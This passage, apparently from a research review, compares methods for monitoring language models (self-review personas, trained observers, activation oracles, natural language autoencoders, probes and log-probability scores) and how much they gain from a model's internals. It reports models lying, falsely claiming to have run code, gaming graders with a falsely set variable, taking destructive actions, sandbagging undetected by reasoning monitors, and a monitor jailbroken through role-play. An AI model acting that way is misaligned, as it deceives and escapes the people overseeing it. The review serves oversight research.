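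The best result required only the weights and a saved transcript, not the cache from the original run. An outsider with the weights could therefore have run the best reviewer days after the conversation. The masked version loses its main advantage once the cache is gone.

The masked persona's advantage is that it uses less compute, because it doesn't reread the conversation. Rereading the 1,000-token conversation from the earlier compute example takes 140 trillion operations, and writing a 200-token review takes another 28 trillion, so the masked persona needs about a sixth of the total. Dietz and colleagues propose a hybrid that would reserve a few neurons for the persona and leave the rest unaltered, but they haven't built it.

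### An observer trained on checkable questions

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison between a model and an equally trained outsider. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a third role beside user and assistant, called the observer, and trained it with an adapter to answer checkable questions about the assistant. For questions about future behaviour, they sampled five replies to a prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions about what the replies had in common. For questions about past behaviour, they hid an instruction in the system prompt, such as talking like a pirate, and trained the observer to infer it from the reply.

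They then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered, such as changing an ethical judgement to please the user, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, and falsely claiming to have run code. Each method answered a yes-or-no question about a transcript.

| Who answered the question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same training, asked about itself | 0.877 |
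| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Untrained assistant, asked about itself | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small with the observer's training data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super with the observer's training data | 0.647 |

The last two rows are the control, two larger models trained on the same questions about Qwen. Both did much worse than the observer, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But they also did worse than an outside model without this training, so the training may have suited them badly. If so, the control overstates the benefit of shared weights.

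The observer also performed worse when it had to reason before answering. Its mean AUROC was then 0.823, compared with 0.822 for GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model that read the transcript. The researchers think the answer format caused most of the drop, because a stated probability such as "20%" is coarser than the log-probabilities they used otherwise. They tested one model and used only 40 coding tasks.

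As with the best version of the persona, the main result didn't depend on a preserved cache. The researchers sampled transcripts from the original Qwen and gave them to the version trained as the observer.

### Turning activations into text

An activation verbaliser takes a model's activations as input and produces text about them, whereas a persona or an observer reads a whole conversation. The two main kinds of verbaliser, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, both start as copies of the model whose activations they describe.

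An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about a target model's activations. An engineer runs the target model on some text and copies the activations of one or more tokens at a chosen layer. Each token's activations form a list of numbers of the same length as the list that represents an input token, so the engineer can insert them into the oracle's input in place of ordinary tokens and add a question in words. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" It compared the oracle's scores for the two answers, then repeated the question with the answers in the other order in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

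Researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers. For example, if a model has been instructed to bring up quantum mechanics, they can take activations from the conversation and train the oracle to answer that the assistant will talk about it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training on about a million examples, using activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model. Because the oracle is only an adapter, training took 90 hours of GPU time for Llama-3.3-70B. The same oracle could then read activations from fine-tuned versions of its model without further training.

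Oracles can learn only from examples whose answers someone already has. Natural language autoencoders avoid this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation list h into a written description z. The second, the reconstructor, has only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. The training minimises the average squared error:

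L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstruction. With two activations, h = (0.6, 0.8) and R(z) = (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The researchers compare this with the error from always guessing the average activation. If that baseline error were 0.32, the description would explain 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 75% of the variance.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so both are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text. After this warm-up, the descriptions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. This rises to 60% to 80% after full training.

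The training doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two copies could have ended up using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 ends one rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit", and the verbaliser's description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then produced a mouse rhyme about half the time.

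This takes too much compute for routine monitoring. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a model less than half the size of Llama-3.3-70B, took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours. The verbaliser then generates up to 500 tokens for each token it reads, so describing a 1,000-token conversation takes up to half a million tokens. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, which avoids training a new one for each version, although reconstructions got noticeably worse for the largest model they tested.

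### Invented content

Verbalisers generate false details. In the rhyme example, the autoencoder's description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to the text, which did not contain them. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such false claims, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training.

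In these descriptions, claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and look for other evidence to confirm them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and references to Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the reply switched languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found training examples that paired an English translation of a foreign-language prompt with a reply in the original language.

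That kind of check works for claims about text and data. Claims about what the model was "thinking" are much harder to check, and they are the reason to use a verbaliser.

Another problem with oracles is that the question suggests an answer. In one test of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, the activations came from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, but the oracle produced a confident story about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question changed evaluation scores by as much as 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. The paper also found that an oracle's stated confidence gave almost no information about whether its answer was right.

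Adapters that report on a model's behaviour can fail in the same way. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an earlier method, Introspection Adapters, on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with known hidden behaviours. One version, for example, answers in French whenever a particular string appears in the prompt. The earlier adapter found some behaviours nearly every time and missed others completely. For those it missed, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model didn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented reports, but it needs the model's fine-tuning data as well as its weights.

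A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the objection that a description can identify an activation without being informative about it. It cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions from a related system could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high score mainly as a sign that the system could convert activations to text and back, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

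Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their quantitative tests. So although the tests show that descriptions improve with training, they can't show that a verbaliser finds anything a reader of the transcript would miss. To show that, researchers need cases where the activations or weights contain something that the text doesn't reveal.

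The corrupted model with its invented biases is such a case. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5 and asked it to find the motive behind the model's odd habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The other tools included sparse autoencoders, which break activations into learned components. Someone must then inspect and name those components, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. The auditor's success rates aren't comparable to the 96% from Dietz and colleagues, because their persona only had to judge individual replies and was trained to do so.

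### Findings that outsiders can't repeat

Anthropic now uses evidence from activations in its system cards, which describe the capabilities and safety of new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to Anthropic, analysis of the model's internals indicates that it is aware the actions are transgressive while it carries them out. Outsiders may be able to provoke these actions, but they can't test the claim about awareness without the activations.

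The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an earlier case, in which the model was told not to use macros in a training task. It used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. Anyone reading the script could see that this was false. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though nothing in the model's output mentioned a grader. To repeat this finding, an outsider would need the training transcript, the right checkpoint of the model and an autoencoder that works on it, all of which Anthropic holds.

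Anthropic has also used autoencoders to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test without saying so. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

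These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply if any description mentioned a test. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, this method found signs that the model was aware of being tested less often than the model stated it openly, so it can miss obvious cases. Better evidence that the measure tracks something real is that it rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, fell when they weakened it, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. They recommend using it to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model "believes" anything.

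The result matters for outside evaluators because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter post on that model's system card, quotes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed the model's representations of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more open to misuse in real use than its test results suggest, or noticing a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, and that mechanism would also work in real use. An outsider with only API access can't run the experiment that might decide between them.

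Even a finding about a model's outputs can be hard to replicate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in its system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. In their setup, the model nearly always gave an even number. They note that this doesn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API, because the behaviour is sensitive to the sampling settings.

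Anthropic has released its training code and several autoencoders for open-weight models, so outside researchers can test the method, but they can't test what Anthropic reports about Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers have recently called for claims about model internals to be falsifiable and reproducible.

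### Shared blind spots

Dietz and colleagues found one gap that a self-monitor may share with its model. Their persona recognised most kinds of misconduct that its training had left out, but it was very bad at spotting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. The researchers suggest that a model usually has some internal information that its praise is undeserved when it flatters a user, but it may not represent a figure as false when it invents one. In that case, the persona has nothing to report.

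Verbalisers may also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether an oracle can put it into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that are blind to particular concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) can't verbalise the trigger even though other methods can find it in the activations. If so, an autoencoder made from that model might miss the trigger too.

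A monitor can also be lenient, approving a reply even when it has the information to reject it. Dietz and colleagues found many reviews that correctly described the exploited bias, argued that exploiting it was legitimate in that case, and ended with PASS. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when asked about it. The observer, using nearly the same weights, identified the claim as false. It also did better than an assistant with equivalent training that had to answer in the first person. Some leniency therefore seems to come from the role rather than the weights, and retraining can reduce it. Neither experiment compared how strictly a model judges its own replies and equally bad replies from another model, which would measure leniency directly.

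More seriously, whatever corrupts the assistant may also corrupt its monitor. Training the observer also changed the assistant. When the researchers questioned the retrained assistant directly, its mean AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They think changes to the assistant could plausibly affect the observer too, and they advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, since this could teach it to evade the observer. They haven't tested the observer on a model with a hidden objective. Dietz and colleagues have tested their persona on such a model, and it overcame the model's training to deny having one. But that training was aimed at ordinary questioning, not at resisting an adapter.

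The monitor also reads whatever an attacker has written. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main model, the persona never wrongly passed a harmful reply. An automated attacker that targeted the persona directly succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly by drawing it into a role-play about hypnosis. Adding a sentence to the instruction stopped the attacks on one model for at least 50 attempts but made no difference on another.

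Using more models from the same family doesn't guarantee an independent review. In Anthropic's autoencoder research, Claude models wrote the practice summaries, judged whether the descriptions were true and graded the auditor's reports. The researchers checked some of this by hand. Two of them reviewed 186 descriptions for signs of test awareness and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This is a good check on the grader, but it can't reveal anything the descriptions leave out.

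A developer that used both a self-monitor and an outside model would probably catch cases that either one alone would miss. When the Qwen observer and GLM-5.3 both reasoned before answering, their average scores were almost identical, but the observer was clearly better at detecting flattery and GLM-5.3 was better at detecting lies under pressure.

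## What a monitor gains from the original activations

An outside model such as GLM-5.3 can sometimes judge a transcript as well as a monitor that shares the model's weights, so a developer needs a reason to read its own model's activations. Doing so may take less compute, give earlier warning, or provide information that the text doesn't contain. Arguments for activation monitoring often treat these as one benefit, but the evidence for each is very different.

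The best-supported gain is a saving in computation, since Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's probes both need far less than a model that reads the text. Even a probe that only reached the conclusions of a careful reader would be worth having, because it would need almost no extra computation to reach them. But the saving is available only to whoever is already running the model. It also doesn't extend to verbalisers, which need more computation than a text reader and so must offer some other benefit to be worth using.

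### The privileged access hypothesis

The privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026). For each task, they used an existing research method to establish the right answer about a target model, then trained several "explainer" models to give that answer.

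In the first task, the explainer received a component of the target's activations as a list of numbers and had to describe the kind of text that triggers it, such as city names. The second task was to predict the result of activation patching. For example, the target read "Paris is the capital of" with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the target's next word would change and, if so, to what. In the third task, input ablation, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a line such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed.

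| Task and measure | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions, graded out of 100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Descriptions of whole activations, correlation × 100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 21 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Activation patching, exactly right | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 54% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Input ablation, exactly right | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 58% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

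The target did better in every comparison and learned faster. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final grade on component descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% of its final grade, which was lower than Llama's. Training was still essential, since an untrained Qwen3-8B got only 5% of the patching questions and 9% of the hint questions exactly right.

"Itself" is slightly loose, because the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target, which stays unchanged. The explainer can also be a different model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, described Llama-3.1-8B's activations about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, scoring 34 on whole activations. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's.

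Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage in results like these merely follows from the architecture. Each model computes in its own system of numbers, so it can use its own activations directly, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B support this. It scored 13 on whole activations when the translation step was randomly initialised and 34 when that step was trained beforehand.

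An advantage that comes from the architecture is still useful for monitoring. Singh and colleagues ask whether a model represents its own states as its own, which is a question about introspection, but an operator only needs the monitor to be right. Their objection does narrow what the first two tasks show, which is that a copy of the target reads the target's activations more easily. The tasks don't show that those activations reveal anything a text reader couldn't work out.

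The hint task avoids the translation problem because the explainer gets only text, yet the target still led by 25 percentage points. This is probably because a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself to work out what Qwen would say without the hint. That advantage comes from shared weights and doesn't require the activations from the original run.

### Explanations in ordinary words

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a smaller advantage across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They asked each model for a decision and an explanation, for example whether a patient has heart disease and why. Other models then predicted its decision on a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

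gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The models' own explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The gain was larger with the models' own explanations in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanation and 31.7% with an outside model's, so a model that knew only the input and the decision could supply roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Part of the remaining difference may come from the models' written reasoning, which the outside models didn't have. The Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, still had an advantage, but it was the smallest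 of the five.

A model's own explanation can also mislead. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, every predictor that read the explanation got the next decision wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to make the car swerve.

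Anyone with API access can ask for these explanations, which are ordinary text. The study is therefore evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves, but it doesn't show that an outsider would gain anything from the activations.

### Comparisons with text-only readers

Several studies compare activation-reading tools with a reader that has only the text, and the tools often have no advantage. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, re-ran tests that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalisers work. A typical task is to name the currency of a country that the target model has just read about. The verbaliser receives the target's activations, while the baseline, which is the same model, receives the original text. With Llama-3.1-8B, both averaged 64% correct. With Ministral-8B, the verbaliser got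 61% and the baseline 68%. A simpler method that reads one token's activations did much worse than either.

The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most categories, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the better verbaliser, so the verbaliser may only be recovering the prompt indirectly. In another test, they gave the verbaliser information that the target lacked, and it often reported that information as the target's. This would be a serious fault in an audit, because the auditor could attribute to the target information that only the verbaliser has. These verbalisers are older than the activation oracles and natural language autoencoders that developers now use, and the questions were about facts, not misconduct.

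Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the newer tools on unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. It made the mistake in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused it. A good explanation of the mistake should let an observer predict that renaming the parameters would nearly eliminate it.

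Claude Opus 4.8 was the observer. It read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour, first with the transcript alone and then with each of three tools: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions about either of the two main target models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools, and a night of automated attempts to improve the prompts and settings didn't help. All four researchers had previously helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this result.

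The tools changed Opus's answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. An explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

This seems to contradict the success of the same tools on deliberately corrupted models, such as the one whose hidden motive Anthropic's automated auditor sometimes identified. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the behaviour's cause lies. Narrow training adds something to the activations that doesn't come from the prompt. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for an active concept that the conversation never mentions. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often a feature of the prompt, which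 the text reader can already see.

They also tested the privileged access hypothesis by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how prompt changes would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. Li, Guo and colleagues had found a large difference between self-prediction and prediction by the other model, using models from the same two families. The two studies asked different kinds of questions, which may explain the conflicting results. A copy of Qwen can work out which letter it would choose if a hint were missing, but not how often a behaviour would appear across 30 long replies to a different prompt, at least in the single step before it says yes or no.

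Activations may still contain useful information. Karvonen and colleagues could use only behaviours whose cause can be found by changing the prompt, which anyone with API access can do. Developers most want to look inside a model when no such experiment exists, for instance to find out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour. In those cases, nobody has a reliable set of correct answers to test a monitor against. The researchers regard the failure on easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones, but not as proof.

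A test can also appear to require internal information when it doesn't. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which models predicted how strongly they would favour a fact they had learned over a false claim in the prompt. The right answers came from the models' activations, so success looked like self-knowledge. But a simple classifier given only two names from each example, such as "Paris" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. On one measure, it scored 49%, compared with 46% for Llama-3-70B.

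### The same model in different contexts

Models differ in ability as well as access, which weakens comparisons between them. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model with itself. Every trained monitor in the experiment uses the same model, design and training settings, and only the context in which the model processes the conversation differs.

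The conversations come from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model must answer A for yes or B for no. In one run the user adds a hint, such as a remark that the author seems to be in the wrong, and in the other run there is no hint. Let q be the answer with the hint, q_c the answer without it, and q* the answer that the hint favours. Each example then has the label

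y = 1 if q = q* and q_c ≠ q*, and y = 0 otherwise

The researchers discarded cases in which the model didn't follow the hint. In every remaining case the model agrees with the user, and the monitor has to determine whether the hint changed the answer or the model would have given it anyway. The monitor can't determine this from the reply alone, because the reply is a single letter.

The monitor is a very small adapter that works like the masked version of Split Personality Training. After the reply, software adds a question about whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and the monitor outputs yes or no.

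Oldfield and colleagues compared the original context with three controls:

- In the paraphrased control, another model rewrites the forum post in different words with the same meaning.
- In the serialised control, the wording stays the same, but the whole conversation appears inside one user message, with tags that mark who wrote what.
- In the system-prompted control, the wording and the turns stay the same, but an added system message explains that the conversation is a replay.

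They trained and tested a separate monitor for each control, always asking it about the original run. They also tried two simpler methods, asking the untrained model directly and using its log-probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model asked about itself | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
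| Log-probabilities alone | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original context | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original context performed slightly better than the best control for all four models. The largest advantage was 0.014, for Qwen3-32B. For Gemma-4-12B it was 0.004, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. For Qwen3-14B, the original context let the monitor correctly rank about one more pair of cases in every 100.

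A small difference in AUROC can matter more once an operator has set a threshold. The researchers also report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of changed answers detected with the share of alarms that are correct. For Qwen3-32B, F1 was 0.82 with the best control and 0.86 with the original context.

Paraphrasing hurt the monitor's performance much more than reformatting did, but it changes more than the activations. For about one post in six, the hint changed Qwen3-14B's answer to the original or to the paraphrase, but not to both. A monitor that reads the paraphrase is therefore predicting how the model responded to a slightly different question. The other two controls keep the exact words, so they better measure what the original context adds.

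The "original" activations given to the monitor came from a replay. To simplify the experiment, Oldfield and colleagues ran each saved conversation through the model again with the same software versions, numerical precision and batch size. They checked this on Qwen3-14B by training other monitors on the cache from the live run, and the results were almost identical. So at least for short conversations, someone who has the weights and the exact input doesn't need to have recorded the activations during the live run. However, the input has to be complete. The system-prompted control suggests that even one extra system message slightly reduces accuracy, and an outsider who replays a conversation without the developer's hidden system message would have a similar mismatch.

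All three controls process the text with the monitored model's own weights. The 0.95 for reformatted text therefore shows how little the exact context matters once a monitor has those weights. The experiment doesn't include a separate text-reading model with the same training, so it can't show whether an outsider without the weights could do as well.

### Where log-probabilities fail

The log-probability method needs no training and no activations. It subtracts the log-probability of the answer that the hint favours from that of the other answer:

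score = log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.95, the score is log(0.05) − log(0.95) = −2.94. At a probability of 0.67, the score is −0.71. The higher score is more suspicious because a model that barely agrees with the user would probably have disagreed without the hint.

On the forum posts, this subtraction did better than the paraphrased monitor for every model, and for Qwen3-32B it came within 0.013 of the result with the original context. A customer whose API returns log-probabilities for both answers could run it, so grey-box access gives most of the benefit, at least on this task.

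Every method did worse on the posts where paraphrasing changes the label, but log-probabilities did much worse, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other posts. The model followed the hint in both versions of these posts, so the label can differ only because the model's answer without the hint depended on the wording. The monitor with the original context had the highest average on these posts for all four models, often by a much larger margin than on the full test.

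Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why the original context helps, but log-probabilities plausibly fail because they measure how strongly the model favours an answer after the hint has had its effect. Telling whether the hint changed the answer also requires knowing how strong that effect was. Suppose the model leans towards the hinted answer by 3 points on one post before it sees the hint, and against it by 1 point on another. If the hint adds 1.5 points to the first and 2.5 to the second, the final leads are 4.5 and 1.5, and the smaller lead correctly identifies the answer that the hint changed. Now suppose the initial leanings are only 0.2 points for and 0.2 against. The final leads are 1.7 and 2.3, so choosing the smaller lead picks the wrong post. When the initial leanings are weak, differences in the strength of the hint's effect can outweigh the difference in leanings that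 determines the label.

Log-probabilities were also unreliable on a second task, in which the model reviewed proposed code changes. The hint was a planted note claiming that a human had already approved the change. For Qwen3-14B, log-probabilities scored 0.56, little better than guessing, while the monitor with the original context scored 0.94. For Gemma-4-12B, log-probabilities scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the monitor had too little training data for Gemma. For both models, the monitor again scored about 0.01 higher than the best control. The researchers couldn't test the larger Qwen and Gemma models because each either accepted nearly all the changes or rejected nearly all of them.

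All of these results come from one-token answers, with the models' written reasoning switched off. This made the experiment clean, because each conversation had exactly two possible outcomes. An agent that works for hours produces thousands of tokens and may do harm through a series of steps, none of them decisive. For such an agent, there may be no single pair of log-probabilities to compare, and nobody knows whether the benefit of the original context would grow or disappear.

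### Earlier warning

An activation monitor can score each token as the model writes it and stop a harmful reply partway, as Anthropic's probe does. A text classifier could do this too if it reread the growing reply often enough, so the probe's advantage here is mostly that it needs less compute.

A more ambitious monitor could detect what a model is going to do before any of it appears in the text. Oldfield and colleagues tested a version of this on Qwen3-14B. They gave the monitor only the run without the hint, then included the hint in its question and had it predict whether the model would have changed its answer. The original context again gave better predictions than the controls, so a monitor can benefit from that context even when it doesn't include the model's response to a hint.

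This is closer to measuring how easily a hint sways a model than to giving advance warning. The monitor was told which hint to consider, but a deployed monitor wouldn't know in advance what a user or a web page would say. Anthropic's rhyming experiment is better evidence of advance information, because the word "rabbit" appeared in the description a line before the model wrote it. But that was one couplet, and the researchers chose it to study planning. None of these experiments measures how much time an operator would gain before an agent took a harmful action.

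### Information that the text doesn't contain

To show that a monitor uses information absent from the text, researchers need cases where the text doesn't help. Oldfield and colleagues created some by either adding or subtracting a random list of numbers at one point inside Qwen3-14B. The conversation contained no clue as to which they had done, but the monitor could detect which once the change was large enough. This confirms that such a monitor can read internal information, although the researchers had put that information there themselves.

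Untrained models are much less reliable at this. Singh and colleagues asked several models whether someone had interfered with their activations. Llama-3.1-70B could often distinguish interference from an ordinary conversation. But it also reported interference when the researchers had only written in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. When given both options, it could barely tell the two apart. An investigator who relied on its report might look for tampering inside the model when the cause was visible in the prompt.

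For real misconduct, the most useful measure is how much a good text monitor improves when it also receives internal information. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim applied this measure to probes trained to tell deceptive replies from honest ones. They compared a monitor that could see the probe's score for each token with one that couldn't, and called the improvements "weak but encouraging". The comparison matters because a probe can be accurate and still add little or nothing. If a text monitor detects 80 of 100 deceptive replies and a probe detects 75, but the monitor also detects 74 of those 75, the probe adds only one detection.

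Even a clear improvement wouldn't prove that the probe had found information missing from the text. Anthropic's probe and its Haiku classifier made different mistakes, so they worked better together than either did alone, even though weapons instructions are visible in the text.

The question has become more pressing because the text may be getting less informative. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on monitors that read the chain of thought, where a misbehaving model often reveals what it is doing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, these monitors work less well on Astra than they did on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes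 carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that it found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. The decline is a reason to develop other ways of checking a model, as OpenAI says, but it isn't evidence that activations contain what the reasoning leaves out. OpenAI could test this by running its activation classifiers on the cases that the chain-of-thought monitors missed, but the overview gives no such result.

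## What access these monitors need and why developers withhold it

OpenAI can run its activation classifiers on cases its chain-of-thought monitors missed, because it holds the model, the transcripts and the servers. An outsider would have to ask for access to each of these, and the amount of access needed depends on the monitor. In the table, "build" marks what someone needs to make the monitor, and "run" marks what they need to apply it to a conversation.

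| Need | Text reader | Log-probability score | Probe | Adapter | Verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Run | Run | Build | Both | Build |
| Log-probabilities | No | Run | No | No | No |
| Activations | No | No | Both | Both | Both |
| Weights or fine-tuning access | No | No | No | Both | Both |
| Labelled examples | Optional | To set a threshold | Build | Build | Build, for oracles |
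| The exact checkpoint | No | Run | Both | Both | Both |
| A place in the serving system | To block replies | To block replies | To block replies | To block replies | No (too slow) |

One party can build a probe and another can run it. If a developer supplied labelled activations, an outsider could fit a probe without the model's weights, because fitting uses nothing else. The outsider could then send the probe back for the developer to run, since a linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B is only 8,193 numbers. An outsider couldn't build a verbaliser this way, because it starts as a copy of the monitored model and so requires the weights.

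A monitor built as an adapter may not require access to the model's weights. The most accurate version of the split-personality reviewer had its adapter switched on for the whole conversation, so building and using it requires only the ability to fine-tune the model and submit a transcript. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. In principle, a customer of a fine-tuning service could train such a reviewer for a closed model if the service accepted training data about misconduct. The masked version needs its adapter switched on partway through the conversation, which requires a serving system designed to do that.

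Some labels can be computed without human annotators. Oldfield and colleagues trained their forum-post monitor for Qwen3-14B on about 7,900 examples, and computed each label by running the model with and without the hint. Anyone who can query a model could make labels this way. The method doesn't work for fraud or data theft, where somebody has to find or invent the examples.

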